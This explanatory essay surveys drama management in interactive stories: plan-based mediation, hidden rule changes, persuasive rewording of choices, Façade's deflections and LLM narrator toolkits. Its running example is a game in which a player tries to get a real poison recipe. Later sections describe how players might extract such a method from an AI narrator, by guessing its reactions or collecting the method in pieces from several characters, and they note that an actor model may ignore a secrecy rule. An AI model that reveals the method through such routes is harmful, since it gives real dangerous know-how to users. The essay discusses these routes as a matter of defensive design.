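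Harris timed each response on a desktop computer of the period, averaging three runs. Reordering took 0.01 seconds, substitution 0.04, disablement 0.06 and aversion 0.07. Accommodating the sabotage took 1.17 seconds, about 17 times as long as aversion, because the planner had to rebuild much of the story. These figures come from a single scenario, and no players took part. Harris also gave the program the spy's plan, so the experiment did not test plan recognition, which is probably the hardest part.

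A detective heading for the back room may be after the formula book, but may also be hiding from a suspect or looking for the cat. Reactive mediation waits for the player to act. Proactive mediation can shut out a player who would never have opened the book, and that player will not know there was a mistake to complain about. Harris treats the inferred plan as speculative and intends proactive mediation to supplement reactive mediation, which remains available if the early response comes too late. The same arrangement would suit the recipe, with the firm block at the point where the method would appear.

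Harris writes that when the system has no response ready, it can only let the plan fail or report that the action is impossible, and he considers both extreme. Both are extreme for a plot problem, but in the case of the recipe, reporting that the action is impossible is an open refusal, which may be needed as a last resort to enforce a firm limit.

### Rewriting only what the player has not seen

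Changing the story world can look stranger than making a shot miss. Harris gives the example of a player who opens a book out of curiosity and sees it close by itself. He leaves it to authors to add conditions about what the player can observe.

Robertson and Young based their perceptual experience management (2018) on such conditions. As Fisher and colleagues summarize it, the system preserves the world and events that the player has perceived but may revise anything else. The system can therefore leave open whether the apothecary's back room contains a formula book until the detective looks inside. If the detective has glimpsed a book through the window, the book has to exist, but the system can still change the text, which the detective hasn't read.

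The same idea applies to rules as well as facts. Robertson, Cardona-Rivera and Young, in *Invisible Dynamic Mechanic Adjustment in Virtual Reality Games*, begin with a rule change that players can see. In the fantasy game *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim*, characters die when their health runs out, but those the plot still needs drop to one knee instead. A player who attacks both kinds can tell that the characters who kneel are protected.

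In their example, a wounded mercenary's love interest is supposed to heal him with a magic potion, but the player, as the mercenary, already carries an identical potion and drinks it first. An ordinary intervention would make the player's potion do nothing, but the love interest's potion would then work, revealing that the system had intervened. Instead, if the player has seen nothing to show that magic potions heal, the system moves the story into a version of the world where they are useless, and the love interest takes the mercenary to a doctor in town.

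To do this, the system stores several sets of rules and a short list of statements about what the player observes, such as that players observe everything in their location. Before switching to a new set of rules, it compares the story so far with an alternative history under those rules. Every fact the player observed must also be true at the same point in the alternative, and every action the player observed must be the same. In the potion story, this method raised the number of branches that reached the author's goals from four to five. This shows that the method works, but only on a very small example that the team built for the purpose.

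Making the poison harmless in the story, as with the potion, would not help in the village example, because the recipe would still work outside the story. The system has to change the recipe itself. If nobody in the story has yet identified the poison, the system can choose an invented plant, say gravebell, and let the apothecary explain in detail how many roots to dig up and how long to steep them. The player then gets a full answer, which none of the other methods can offer.

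The switch is no longer possible once the village doctor has named a real poison. It also won't satisfy a player who asks which real plant gravebell corresponds to, because no change to the story can answer that safely. A designer who anticipates the problem can avoid needing the switch by writing gravebell into the mystery from the start.

### Do players notice when a rule changes?

Robertson and colleagues tested whether hiding these changes is worth the effort. They recruited 115 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 86 who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly. Each person read ten short Wild West stories one line at a time and made one choice in each. The first three stories were practice.

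In one story, the player sells fake medicine and has read that it cannot heal anything. Two men lie shot in a tavern, and the player chooses which to treat. The man they treat dies in the consistent version, while the medicine heals him in the inconsistent version. Researchers timed how long people took to read the sentence reporting this outcome, which was always 18 syllables long.

After excluding 11 outliers from 602 readings, the team found an average of 2,058 milliseconds for consistent outcomes and 2,302 for inconsistent ones. The 244-millisecond difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017) and close to what earlier research on reading had found, but it is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The analysis appears to treat the readings as independent although each person supplied up to seven, which may make the result look more certain than it is.

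Robertson and colleagues conclude that players notice when established rules change. The slower reading time suggests that the sentence was harder to fit into the story, but it doesn't show whether anyone suspected a hidden manager, or minded. The readers also knew from ordinary life that snake oil doesn't cure bullet wounds, and the team leaves open whether players would be as sensitive to a rule they had learned only from a game. Above all, the experiment tested visible contradictions, not whether people miss the changes that the new method is designed to hide.

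In virtual reality, it is harder to tell what a player has observed, because someone in a headset may be in the same room as an object and never look at it. The team therefore proposes judging this from the headset's position, direction and field of view, and from whether anything blocks the line of sight. The rule would also treat objects within about two metres differently from those up to 30 metres away, because people attend to them differently. The team has not tried this with players either, and their experiment used only text.

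Players may notice a change to the story world even if it contradicts nothing they have seen. This is true even in text games, where it seems easier to track what players know because they can be assumed to have seen whatever was on the screen. A detective who has never entered the back room may still expect an apothecary to own a formula book and find its absence suspicious. Two friends who play the same village may compare notes and discover that the miller died of different poisons.

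### Repetition, contradiction and free text

The simplest way to withhold the recipe is to interrupt the scene. When the player asks the apothecary about quantities, the church bell rings and she hurries off before answering. This works once, but by the third bell the player knows the interruptions are deliberate and can't take the scene seriously.

When a player keeps asking, a lasting reason for blocking an action is more convincing than a series of accidents. For example, a character asked for a poison recipe might say that her late father mixed the poison and never taught her how. She can give the same answer on the tenth request as on the first, and the repetition will seem in character rather than like a malfunction. But the system must then keep the rest of the story consistent with this fact. If she later explains how to mix a sleeping draught in her father's style, the player will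 notice the contradiction.

Fisher and colleagues warn that such a contradiction may make players doubt all their expectations. If knives pass harmlessly by the apothecary but wound the innkeeper, the player may wonder what else in the village obeys special rules. According to Robertson and colleagues, later plan-based systems dropped intervention because it can break the suspension of disbelief. Dropping it is acceptable when the worst result is a lost plot, but a system that must withhold a recipe needs some way to make an attempt fail.

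A system that blocks an action can still give the attempt consequences in the story. Fisher and colleagues, who had people play the manager's part in an experiment, borrow from improvised theatre the idea that a refused action becomes a new event. "The Adventurer steals the sword" becomes "the Adventurer tries to steal the sword and fails", and the guard can then arrest the Adventurer. Likewise, the apothecary might tell the constable that the detective has been asking about doses. The player doesn't get the recipe, but asking for it has made the detective a suspect.

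Hiding the steering doesn't give the player any of this. Fisher and colleagues observe that proactive and perceptual methods let a manager intervene "less overtly, but not necessarily less obtrusively." The guard outside the power room looks natural, but he prevents the sabotage as completely as unbreakable controls would. The rewritten world can also become a little odd even when no action visibly fails. Harris admits that the boss in his example has no evident reason to take the stairs that day.

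Free text poses a more basic difficulty. A planner works from what Riedl and Bulitko call a domain theory, a list of every possible action and the conditions under which it can happen. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiment chose from a fixed menu of actions such as attacking, buying and giving. A player who types can ask the apothecary for the recipe, ask what her grandmother used on rats, tell her to write a label for the bottle, or have the detective dream about her notebook. No designer will list all of these, let alone prepare a failure mode for each.

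Exceptional actions are defined by their effect, not their wording, which offers a way around part of the problem. All four requests are harmful only if the player is shown a working method. A system could therefore leave the player's sentences unclassified and check each reply for a working method before showing it. This is an inference from the planning work, which needed no such check because an author had written down every action's effects in advance. With an AI narrator, another program would have to assess whether the recipe in the apothecary's lines would work.

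## Influencing which option the player chooses

A drama manager can also leave the story world unchanged and reword the player's choices. Every branch stays open, but the manager describes one option in a way that appeals to this particular player and makes the others sound less appealing. This can shift enough choices to be useful for managing pace and taste, but it can't enforce a ban because some players will still pick a less appealing option.

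### Several wordings for the same branch

In an ordinary gamebook, one line of text leads to each branch. In *Data-Driven Personalized Drama Management*, Yu and Riedl (2013) adapted two such books, *The Abominable Snowman* and *The Lost Jewels of Nabooti*. They kept the original lines and added two more leading to most branches, which appealed to different motives.

Many of these lines appear in *A Data-Driven Approach for Personalized Drama Management* (Yu, 2015). In the first book, the player decides whether to look for the Yeti near Everest or near Annapurna. The lines for Everest include a promise of fame and a warning that the player may never get another chance to go there. One line for Annapurna is a warning that Everest is too dangerous. Yu and Riedl drew on ten tactics: expert opinion, scarcity, consistency, social proof, reasoning, piling up arguments, and the desires for friendship,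 safety, money and fame.

The manager has to predict which lines a player will like. It uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, which looks for patterns in many people's ratings and uses them to fill in the ratings that a new player hasn't given. At each choice, it follows these steps:

1. Pick the branch that the player should take next.
2. Predict how the player would rate every wording of every branch.
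3. Show the highest-rated wording for the target branch and the lowest-rated wording for each of the others.
4. Let the player choose.
5. Record the player's ratings of the wordings on the screen, to improve later predictions.
6. Continue with the branch the player chose, and start again.

Yu later fitted an equation to players' choices that shows how much the wording could matter. If a is the predicted rating of the target's best wording and b is the predicted rating of the other branch's worst, the chance that the player takes the target branch is

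P = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.086 + 1.151a − 1.092b))

Suppose the detective in the village mystery can ask the apothecary either who bought the poison or how she made it. On a scale of 1 to 5, the three wordings of the first question have predicted ratings of 4, 3 and 2, and those of the second have 5, 3 and 2. If the screen showed the best wording of each, the equation would give a 32% chance that the detective asks who bought the poison. The manager instead shows the wording rated 4 for the first question and the one rated 2 for the second, which raises the chance to 92%, although the detective is just as curious about the recipe.

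Even with the most lopsided pair on the scale, 5 against 1, the player has about a 0.9% chance of choosing the other branch. As with hints, the risk accumulates, reaching about 4% over five such choices.

### How far the wording moved players

Yu and Riedl recruited 121 people on Mechanical Turk to train the system. Each person read six stories and rated the option wordings they saw, which came from a set of 214. The best method correctly predicted a player's choice about 80% of the time, even in a book for which it had none of that player's ratings.

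In the test, another 72 people read five stories from *The Lost Jewels of Nabooti* with randomly chosen wordings, so that the system could learn their tastes, and then one from *The Abominable Snowman* with steering. The manager always aimed for the leftmost branch on the story's diagram for 43 of them, and the rightmost for the other 29. Players steered toward the leftmost branch took it 74.1% of the time, compared with 53.9% in the unsteered training data. For the rightmost branch, the figures were 70.8% with steering and 44.5% without.

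The targets were unrelated to what players would enjoy, so the test measured how well the algorithm could steer players, not whether steering benefited them. The same algorithm could lead players to worse stories, and it could also be used outside stories. Yu suggests using it in online shopping to influence customers toward a product the system has selected.

Steering worked less well where players already had a strong preference. At one fork in *The Abominable Snowman*, 84% of unsteered players kept hunting the Yeti rather than drop the quest. Without that fork and another where players strongly favored one option, the success rates rise to 79.6% and 75.9%. A detective who has come for the recipe also has a strong preference, so the method is probably weakest against the player who most needs redirecting.

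The study also has a flaw that may exaggerate the effect of the wording. The manager showed two wordings for its target and only one for each other branch. At a two-way fork, a player choosing randomly among the three lines would reach the target 67% of the time. Yu acknowledges this problem in the thesis and adds that players might guess the manager's target from the number of lines.

### Choosing a target that players will reach

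In *Optimizing Players' Expected Enjoyment in Interactive Stories*, Yu and Riedl (2015) tested whether steering makes stories more enjoyable. In 2013 they had only simulated this by giving each ending an invented score. Steering raised the average score from 3.21 to 4.0 in one version. In the 2015 study, they predicted each player's own ratings and compared three ways of picking the target. They also repeated the best method with a single wording per branch, which removes the flaw in the earlier test.

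| How the manager picks its target | Wordings for the target | Rating without steering | Rating with steering | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending with the highest predicted rating | 2 | 3.41 | 3.50 | 65.7% |
| Branch whose endings have the highest average | 2 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 64.6% |
| Ending with the highest rating × chance of reaching it | 2 | 3.14 | 3.96 | 81.3% |
| Ending with the highest rating × chance of reaching it | 1 | 3.28 | 3.74 | 70.8% |

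Steering players toward their favorite ending did not significantly raise ratings (p = 0.263). A player who misses that ending may land in a part of the story with nothing they like. The other methods did raise ratings significantly, and the most effective one did so by aiming for endings the player was likely to reach.

The last row is the fairest test of wording alone, but it is hard to interpret. The manager chose targets that players were already likely to reach, so some of the 70.8% would have gone there without steering. Players also had to rate each option before choosing, which probably made them pay more attention to the wording than an ordinary player would. The evidence supports a real but moderate effect, though its size is uncertain.

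The best method also ignores where the player goes if the steering fails, which matters for safety. It scores an ending by multiplying its predicted rating by the chance of reaching it. Suppose the detective has an 80% chance of reaching a confession scene rated 5, but gets the recipe otherwise. That plan scores 4.0. A visit to the inn, rated 4, has a 90% chance of success and scores 3.6, and the worst alternative is a dull evening. The manager chooses the confession because its score is higher. A safer manager would first exclude any plan that could lead to the recipe, then add up the value of every place the player might end up.

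### Generating persuasion during the story

Writing three lines for every branch is a lot of work. David Roberts, Charles Isbell and their collaborators had already tried to generate the persuasion with software. Roberts (2008) called this approach computational influence in *Computational Influence for Training and Entertainment*. It was partly a response to the complaint that drama managers were forcing events on players.

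Roberts, Narayanan and Isbell (2009), in *Learning to Influence Emotional Responses for Interactive Storytelling*, took six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion, which salespeople use every day:

- **Reciprocation:** people feel obliged to return a favor.
- **Consistency:** they want to act in line with what they have already said or done.
- **Social proof:** they look to others like themselves to decide what to do.
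- **Liking:** they more readily agree to requests from someone they like.
- **Authority:** they feel a duty to obey people in authority.
- **Scarcity:** they want something more when it may soon be unavailable.

The system in *Computational techniques for reasoning about and shaping player experiences in interactive narratives* (Roberts, 2010) uses these in three stages. It selects a story goal with a Markov decision process, chooses a pattern of influence that might lead the player to that goal, and turns the pattern into sentences with language templates. In the village, it might first decide that the detective should ask about customers. It could then choose scarcity, which requires something that is about to disappear, and fill in a template to announce that a customer is leaving on the evening coach.

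A pilot study in *Using Influence and Persuasion to Shape Player Experiences*, by Roberts, Furst and colleagues, indicated that persuasion tactics could guide decisions in an online story with choices. In *I want to slay that dragon* (2010), a small study, Figueiredo and Paiva steered players down a specific path by attributing advice to an expert. Their *I'm Sure I Made the Right Choice!* (2011) describes a system they designed to select tactics during play.

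*Lessons on Using Computationally Generated Influence for Shaping Narrative Experiences* (Roberts and Isbell, 2014) reports the fullest test of generated influence. Roberts and Isbell built two versions of the generator, put them in an interactive story and compared players' experiences with and without influence. The influenced players' stories came closer to the author's goals, and the study found no significant difference in how much control players felt they had. That result doesn't rule out a modest loss of control, and it concerns perceived agency, which could stay the same while the system made more of the decisions. Roberts and Isbell also report "varying degrees of success" in generating influence.

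### Reminding players of what they chose

A story can also persuade through the player's memory, without arguing for an option. In *Manipulating Narrative Salience in Interactive Stories Using Indexter’s Pairwise Event Salience Hypothesis*, Farrell, Ware and Baker (2019) expected people to prefer endings that remind them of earlier events. In their model, one event brings another to mind if the two share a character, time, place, cause or goal. They wrote a prison story that could end in revenge or escape, and arranged the earlier events to share these features with one of the endings.

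Three versions failed. In the first, readers made no choices before the ending. In the second, they made choices unrelated to either ending, such as where a prisoner should hide a knife. In the third, they chose the key events, but both options pointed to the same ending. For example, a prisoner being punished could pick up trash along the highway or mow the grass beside it.

The fourth version offered options that really differed, such as working along the highway or cleaning a bathroom. Among 124 readers who had made at least one choice connected to the target ending, the odds of picking an ending were 2.67 times as high when it was the target. If half of readers would otherwise have chosen an ending, making it the target would raise that share to about 73%. The result (p < 0.0076) remains significant after a simple correction for testing four versions.

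Farrell and colleagues conclude that people tend to choose endings that remind them of their own meaningful choices. The steering therefore depended on players having already had some agency. In the village, a detective who chose to comfort the miller's daughter might prefer a scene at the mill to one in the apothecary's back room. The manager would not need to disparage the back room, and the mill scene would follow from something the player had done.

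### The apothecary's options, written twice

Suppose the apothecary has admitted selling the poison, and the manager's goal is for the detective to ask who bought it. The same tactics can give the player reasons that help with the decision, or pressure the player without helping them decide.

| Tactic | An honest reason | An exploited bias |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You promised the miller's daughter a name. Ask who bought the poison. | You nodded when she mentioned her customers. It would be odd to change the subject now. |
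| Scarcity | One of her customers is leaving on the evening coach. Ask who bought the poison. | Ask who bought the poison now, or lose your chance forever. (She will be in the shop all week.) |
| Social proof | Two witnesses saw the same man leave the shop. Ask if he bought the poison. | Every good detective asks who bought the poison. |
| Authority | The doctor says the miller swallowed the poison that morning. Ask who bought it the day before. | The mayor is an important man, and he would ask who bought the poison. |

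The manager also has to word the option it is steering the detective away from. An honest wording might give the detective true information about the investigation, such as "Ask how she made it, though that won't tell you who used it." A wording that exploits a bias might make the choice embarrassing, such as "Pester the poor woman about her pots, like a crank."

Honesty is harder to judge in a story than in a shop because the system controls the facts. To give the detective a reason to hurry, it can put a customer on the coach. A fair condition would be that the coach really leaves with the customer on it if the detective ignores the warning. Yu's rule was that the new wordings should add no information, but some of them make claims about the story world. One line recommends the valley because most Yeti reports came from there, while a line for the opposite choice says most reports are outdated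 and probably misleading.

Yu and Riedl's algorithm selects lines by their predicted appeal to the player, whether or not they come from the honest column, so it would use false urgency on a player who responds to it. The author has to keep such lines out of the pool. Even the honest lines leave out the system's reason for steering the player, which is that the recipe would work outside the game.

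### Whether an unattractive option is still free

Yu and Riedl argue that their method preserves full agency because it never removes a branch. Roberts, Narayanan and Isbell similarly call agency "strictly preserved", since the player can always decline. But they also want the manager to align players' goals with the author's "without them realizing it". The ethical objection to these tactics begins with this hidden influence.

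Yu's later thesis asked players whether they felt less free, which the 2013 study had not done. It used 15 yes-or-no questions with three groups of 22 or 23 people: one steered, one unsteered, and one that had no choices. Among the steered players, 14% felt that the system had pushed them toward a particular ending, compared with 30% of the unsteered players and 82% of those without choices. But 48% of the steered players sometimes felt they lacked control over the story's direction, compared with 35% of the unsteered players.

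Yu reports no significant difference between the steered and unsteered groups on any question. The p-values printed for that comparison repeat the percentages from the group without choices, apparently by mistake, so the raw percentages are the better guide. The gaps are only a few people, and with groups this small, the study could detect only a large effect. The answers suggest that players rarely notice this kind of steering, but they don't show whether players were free to choose the disfavored option.

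No wording is neutral, and a gamebook's author also picks one line for each branch, so influence alone can't make an option unfree. The manager differs in deliberately searching for the line that this player will like least. One way to judge the result is to imagine showing the player every wording side by side. If they would still choose the same branch, they have lost nothing through the selection. The detective in the earlier calculation would probably switch, so the manager has replaced the detective's preference with its own target.

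An accurate but dull line still lets a determined player find what they want. A player who wants to know about the poison can recognize "Ask how she made it," even if it looks plain beside a dramatic alternative. If the line were "Discuss kitchenware," the player wouldn't recognize it, and the branch would in effect be closed to them.

For the recipe, the designer can avoid the problem by making the branch itself safe. "Ask how she made it" can stay on the menu in its most attractive wording and lead to a scene in which the apothecary lies or explains that her late father did the mixing. The player can still ask but doesn't learn the method, so the manager doesn't need to discourage the choice. The designer can then go back to using wording to steer players between scenes that are all acceptable.

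Steering by wording is riskier in the ferrywoman's case. Suppose her player can send her to the river alone or to the innkeeper's door. If the manager had learned that this player responds to friendship, it would describe a warm welcome at the inn and make the river sound cold and pointless. If the player then chose the inn, the system would learn very little about their state of mind, because the manager had worded the options to produce that choice. The system would be more likely to detect that something was wrong if it described both options plainly.

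## Redirecting through characters and AI narrators

When players type their own lines, a manager has no menu options to reword, so it has to steer through what the characters say and do in reply. *Façade* (2005), a free game by Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern, uses this approach throughout. The player visits two old friends, Grace and Trip, for drinks and watches their marriage fall apart. Players can type anything at any time, including inappropriate remarks and things the game can't understand. Grace and Trip respond to both in much the same way, by reacting briefly and then returning to their quarrel.

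### How Façade chooses its next scene

*Façade*'s drama manager works with beats, dramatic units of about a minute each, such as Grace and Trip arguing over what to pour the guest. In *Integrating Plot, Character and Natural Language Processing in the Interactive Drama Façade*, Mateas and Stern (2003) expected to have about 200 beats. The finished game has 27, and a player meets about 15 of them in a 20-minute visit, according to *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture* (Mateas and Stern, 2005). Writing those 27 beats took about three person-years.

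When a beat ends, the manager sets aside the beats it has already used and those whose preconditions are false. It keeps the ones with the highest priority and scores them by how well they would hold the story to a planned curve of rising and falling tension. If tension now stands at T, should reach T* by the end of this stretch of the curve, and has n beats in which to get there, then a beat that changes tension by d scores

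score = e^(−|(T* − T)/n − d|)

The manager multiplies each beat's score by the author's weight for that beat, then picks the next beat at random, with probability proportional to the result. Suppose tension has to rise by 6 over three beats, or 2 per beat. A quarrel that raises it by 2 scores 1, and a calm chat that leaves it unchanged scores 0.14. With equal weights, the manager picks the quarrel over the chat 88% of the time.

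A low score makes a beat unlikely but still possible, so a designer would have to set any firm limit as a precondition, which excludes the beat completely when it is false.

If the player wanders off during the argument about drinks, Grace and Trip try to coax them back, but if the player persists, the manager may drop the beat and look for one that suits what the player is doing. This works well for steering a plot, but it is a bad way to handle a user who wants a recipe for something dangerous, because it rewards persistence.

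### Turning typed sentences into about 30 acts

Mateas and Stern's *Natural Language Understanding in Façade* describes rules that reduce whatever the player types to one or more of about 30 discourse acts, such as agreeing, criticizing, flirting or mentioning a topic. One rule treats "hello" anywhere in the text as a greeting, another detects the name "Grace", and a third combines them into a greeting to Grace. The rules discard tone and most of the literal meaning. They are deliberately permissive, because Mateas and Stern preferred characters who find some meaning in an odd sentence to characters who keep answering "huh?"

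Each beat then interprets the act in its own way. In *Writing Façade*, Mateas and Stern (2008) explain that when Trip suggests a martini, "yes", "thanks" and a hug all count as accepting it. If the guest mentions divorce instead, the beat has no reply ready, so the game uses a general stock of reactions. Trip responds to the remark, tries to avoid discussing it further and returns to the drinks. The remark can still matter in a later beat, when the couple recount the provocative things their guest has said.

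One act in *Façade* covers vulgar or socially inappropriate language, so it would not catch a polite request for a poison recipe. *Façade* is still safe from that request because every line of its dialogue was written in advance and recorded by actors. At worst, a misunderstanding produces the wrong prepared line.

### Deflecting, taking offence and ending the visit

*Evaluating a Conversation-Centered Interactive Drama* (Mehta, Dow and colleagues, 2007) describes several ways Grace and Trip handle an unwelcome remark. If the game has nothing better, a character acknowledges that the guest spoke and moves on with a line like "Yeah… As I was saying…" If the guest keeps returning to a sore subject, the character it hurts gets angry. If the guest stays rude or keeps making physical advances, the couple can throw the guest out. Ending the visit comes close to a refusal, but it happens inside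 the story, for a reason that any guest would understand.

Mehta and colleagues had 12 people play three versions of the game, then interviewed them while replaying video of the awkward moments. The game identified the player's act correctly 73% of the time, chose a wrong act 9% of the time, found no act 7% of the time and found contradictory acts 3% of the time. Typing problems caused failures another 5% of the time. Players often came up with their own explanations for the deflections, supposing that the characters didn't want to discuss something or were too busy listening to each other. Mateas and Stern had made the couple self-absorbed partly so that ignoring a guest would seem natural.

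Players were much less forgiving when a character announced a wrong interpretation than when they got no real answer. One player suggested that the couple talk in private, and Grace complained that she was being called uncommunicative. The same player asked Grace why she would return her new furniture, meaning that it looked fine, and Grace thanked the player for being honest about her decorating. Mehta and colleagues therefore suggest that when the game detects contradictory acts, it should treat the input as not understood.

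This suggests that the apothecary should be careful about accusations. A detective who asks about the dose may want a recipe, or may want to know whether the miller could have swallowed that much by accident. If the detective is asking for the second reason, "So you mean to poison someone!" would be a serious misreading. The apothecary can say "I don't discuss my measures" in either case.

Deflection also hides how little the game has understood. Mateas and Stern estimate that language understanding fails about 30% of the time, but a critic on the blog Grand Text Auto (2008) felt that failures were rarer because *Façade* recovers from them so cleverly. Still, some replies to normal remarks were so unexpected that the critic began to think about the underlying system. Whether the player thinks the character misheard or declined matters little when the apothecary is asked for the recipe, but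 it matters a great deal with the ferrywoman. *Façade* might classify her remark that nobody would notice if she were gone as an expression of sadness, or might not recognize it as any discourse act, and then the reply could be "Uh huh… Anyway…" Her player may need the system to break character instead.

### A refused action as a new event

A deflection keeps the story moving but gives the player nothing to build on. Improvised theatre is a better model. Anything a performer says or does on stage is called an offer, and the scene advances when the other performers build on it. A refusal can also be an offer, like the failed theft of the sword.

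Fisher and colleagues had 25 students play 34 sessions in anonymous pairs, with one student as an adventurer and the other as a game master who controlled all the other characters. They could communicate only through actions in the game. In 13 of the 29 completed sessions, the adventurer's sense of agency fell at some point. It sometimes fell after the game master locked the adventurer up or rejected an action, but it often recovered quickly once the player had another way forward. In two sessions, it appeared to fall because the game master ignored or undid what the player had contributed.

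Some players who ran out of ways forward turned destructive. One could not find a bandit who had become invisible and began attacking other characters, later explaining that they were "bored and trying to cause problems". Another lost a key to a thief, then saw a guard take the crown they were after, and eventually killed every character in the story. These are interpretations of individual sessions, and the experiment did not compare different ways of refusing, but they suggest that blocking a player badly can make their next move worse.

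For redirection, the following pattern seems reasonable:

1. Acknowledge the action, so that the player can tell it registered.
2. Give it a consequence in the story world.
3. Open another route toward something the player wants.

Suppose the detective asks how many grains the killer used and how long to boil them. The apothecary says nobody has asked her that since the miller died. She takes out her register of everyone who asks about poisons, which the constable may read, and adds the detective's name. Three names are already there, one of them in someone else's handwriting. The detective has learned nothing about doses but now has a better lead.

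The same pattern can handle cruder attempts.

| What the player types | Acknowledgement | Consequence | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| I order her to write the full method on the label. | She picks up her pen, then stops. | She no longer lets the detective touch her stock. | Her few words on the label don't match the writing on the miller's bottle. |
| I threaten to have her shop closed. | She goes pale. | She sends her apprentice for the constable. | On his way out, the apprentice whispers a customer's name. |
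| She tells me everything and I write it all down. | She talks for an hour, and the notebook fills. | The detective now holds evidence that the killer wants. | That night, someone breaks into the detective's room. |

In the last row, the action succeeds completely. The narrator summarizes the confession, as a novelist would, and never quotes the written text. If the player then types "I read my notes aloud", the narrator can describe the listeners' faces instead of quoting the notes.

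If the third step gives players a new clue every time they ask for a recipe, they will learn that asking about poisons is the best way to investigate. The apothecary should therefore offer her register once, and a second request should lead back to the same names.

### Directors and actors

In 2005, when authors still had to write every story event, Mateas predicted that future managers would create events as needed. AI narrators now do this, so they can say far more than Grace and Trip could, but they lack the protection that *Façade* got from its recorded lines. Researchers have responded by placing a manager around the language model, and their approaches differ mainly in how much they leave to the model.

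*OPEN-THEATRE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that controls the story through a script. The scriptwriter divides the script into scenes and gives each one a background, motives for the characters and plotlines to complete before the next scene begins. Language models improvise the dialogue. In a story adapted from the anime *Detective Conan*, a typhoon traps the characters in a station waiting room, and the script has a woman named Masako hand out towels. If the player asks why she seems nervous, she can also answer in keeping with her motives.

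The toolkit can divide the work in several ways. A single model can run the plot and play everyone, or a director model can guide a separate actor model for each character. Xu and colleagues' own design has a director and one shared actor model that plays the whole cast. To compare them, they had AI players with ten personalities, from cooperative to aggressive, play through three scripts, and asked GPT-4o to score the transcripts from 1 to 5. These are the results with the toolkit's memory system switched on:

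| Arrangement | Story coherence | Character consistency | Plot adherence | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 16.8 |
| Director and separate actors | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 40.6 |
| Director and one shared actor | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 25.0 |

The shared actor produced the most coherent stories, though the simplest arrangement followed the plot most closely. None of the scores measures the player's agency or whether the system hid anything from the player. The scores also average all ten personalities, so they don't show how the system handled the aggressive ones, which would be the most useful result for redirection.

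The director steers by instructing the actor, and Xu and colleagues describe no separate check of the actor's lines before the player sees them. A script can include an instruction for the apothecary to keep her methods secret, but the model that plays her may not follow it.

It may also depend on her memory. When the player says something, the toolkit scores earlier events by relevance and importance, then multiplies each score by 1 / (1 + 0.25k), where k is the number of scenes since the event. Suppose the apothecary explains in the first scene that her late father did all the mixing, and the detective asks again in the fifth. Her explanation counts half as much as an equally relevant and important remark from the current scene. The toolkit also summarizes each finished scene, and a summary might leave out her father. She could then contradict herself or answer the question. A firm limit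 should not depend on whether a character remembers an earlier refusal.

### Keeping an explicit world state

Other systems keep a formal record of what is true in the story, separate from the model's prose. Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, store it as three-part facts, such as "apothecary, holds, register". Every action has conditions that must be true beforehand, facts it makes true and facts it makes false. The player's input is only a proposal, and the manager decides what happens.

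A language model first tries to match the proposal to an action already on the list. If nothing fits, it writes a new action, complete with conditions and effects, and the program applies that action only if its conditions hold. Clerc and colleagues built three managers on this base:

- The open manager accepts whatever passes the check and occasionally adds an event of its own.
- The repair manager does the same until the story reaches a dead end where nothing more can happen. It then searches through possible new events for a sequence that makes the ending reachable.
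- The character-driven manager lets each of the other characters act every turn, according to their own goals.

The team tested the managers on a version of *Little Red Riding Hood* in which the player is the hunter, and killing the wolf too early can leave the story unable to continue. In 100 sessions with each manager, GPT-5 mini played the hunter and did the managers' language work.

| Measure (0 to 1) | Open | Repair | Character-driven |
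|---|---|---|---|
| Player agency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Manager's control | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Author's intent | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Robustness | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The repair manager raised the share of stories that reached an ending from 52% to 80%. It automates the third step of the redirection pattern, but only when the story is completely stuck, and the route it opens leads to the author's ending, which the player may not want. The character-driven manager accepted the most proposals and kept almost none of the author's plot.

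"Player agency" here means the share of proposals that the manager applied unchanged. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't measure how players feel or what effect the proposals really have on the world. It also gives odd results for redirection, since the scene with the register would probably count as a loss of agency even though it gives the detective a lead. A manager could score perfectly by accepting every proposal and letting none of them affect the story.

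The check on conditions would do little to protect the recipe. If the detective asks for it in a way that nobody anticipated, the model writes a new action and sets its conditions, which would probably be only that the apothecary is alive and in the room. The check rules out what is impossible in the story, and telling someone a recipe is possible. A designer would have to add a rule, outside the model's control, that rejects any action whose effects include "detective, knows, method".

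An explicit state is more useful for keeping a character's excuse consistent. Once the state includes the fact that the apothecary never learned the method, that fact stays until some action removes it, however many scenes pass.

But the prose can reveal more or less than the story's recorded state contains. The state might contain only the fact that the apothecary distrusts the detective, while the narrator's description of her workbench lists the ingredients and amounts. Or it might include the fact that the detective has the full method in a notebook, which is harmless if the text never shows the page. A rule about facts can keep the story consistent, but the text itself also needs to be checked for dangerous details.

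Clerc and colleagues also describe hybrids that divide the work differently. In one, a conventional planner builds the story and a language model only suggests which possibilities to explore first. In another, the model writes dialogue and descriptions while authored rules control the goals and the game state. In the village, a rule in this second system would make the apothecary evade the question, and the model would choose her words. That leaves less room for surprises, although the model could still reveal too much in her answer.

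### What free text changes

Players who type free text aren't limited to a fixed list of actions, but they get a harmful recipe only if the system writes it. Even a manager that has misjudged the request can still prevent the harm by leaving a detail out of the reply. Stories skip most details, and readers of murder mysteries rarely mind that the book doesn't explain the murder fully enough to carry it out.

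However, withholding a detail takes more than leaving out a number, because players can guess. Suppose 16 doses are plausible. If the apothecary truthfully says whether the right one is above or below a given amount, the player can find it in four questions. She would also reveal it if she turned pale only at the correct figure. Or the player could write out a faulty method and ask her to correct it. Her reaction therefore has to be the same whether the guess is right or wrong.

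A player can also collect the method in pieces, learning the plant from the apothecary, the solvent from her apprentice and the timing from a label. A program that checks only the latest reply might classify each one as harmless. The check has to cover each new reply together with everything the player has already learned, including from other characters.

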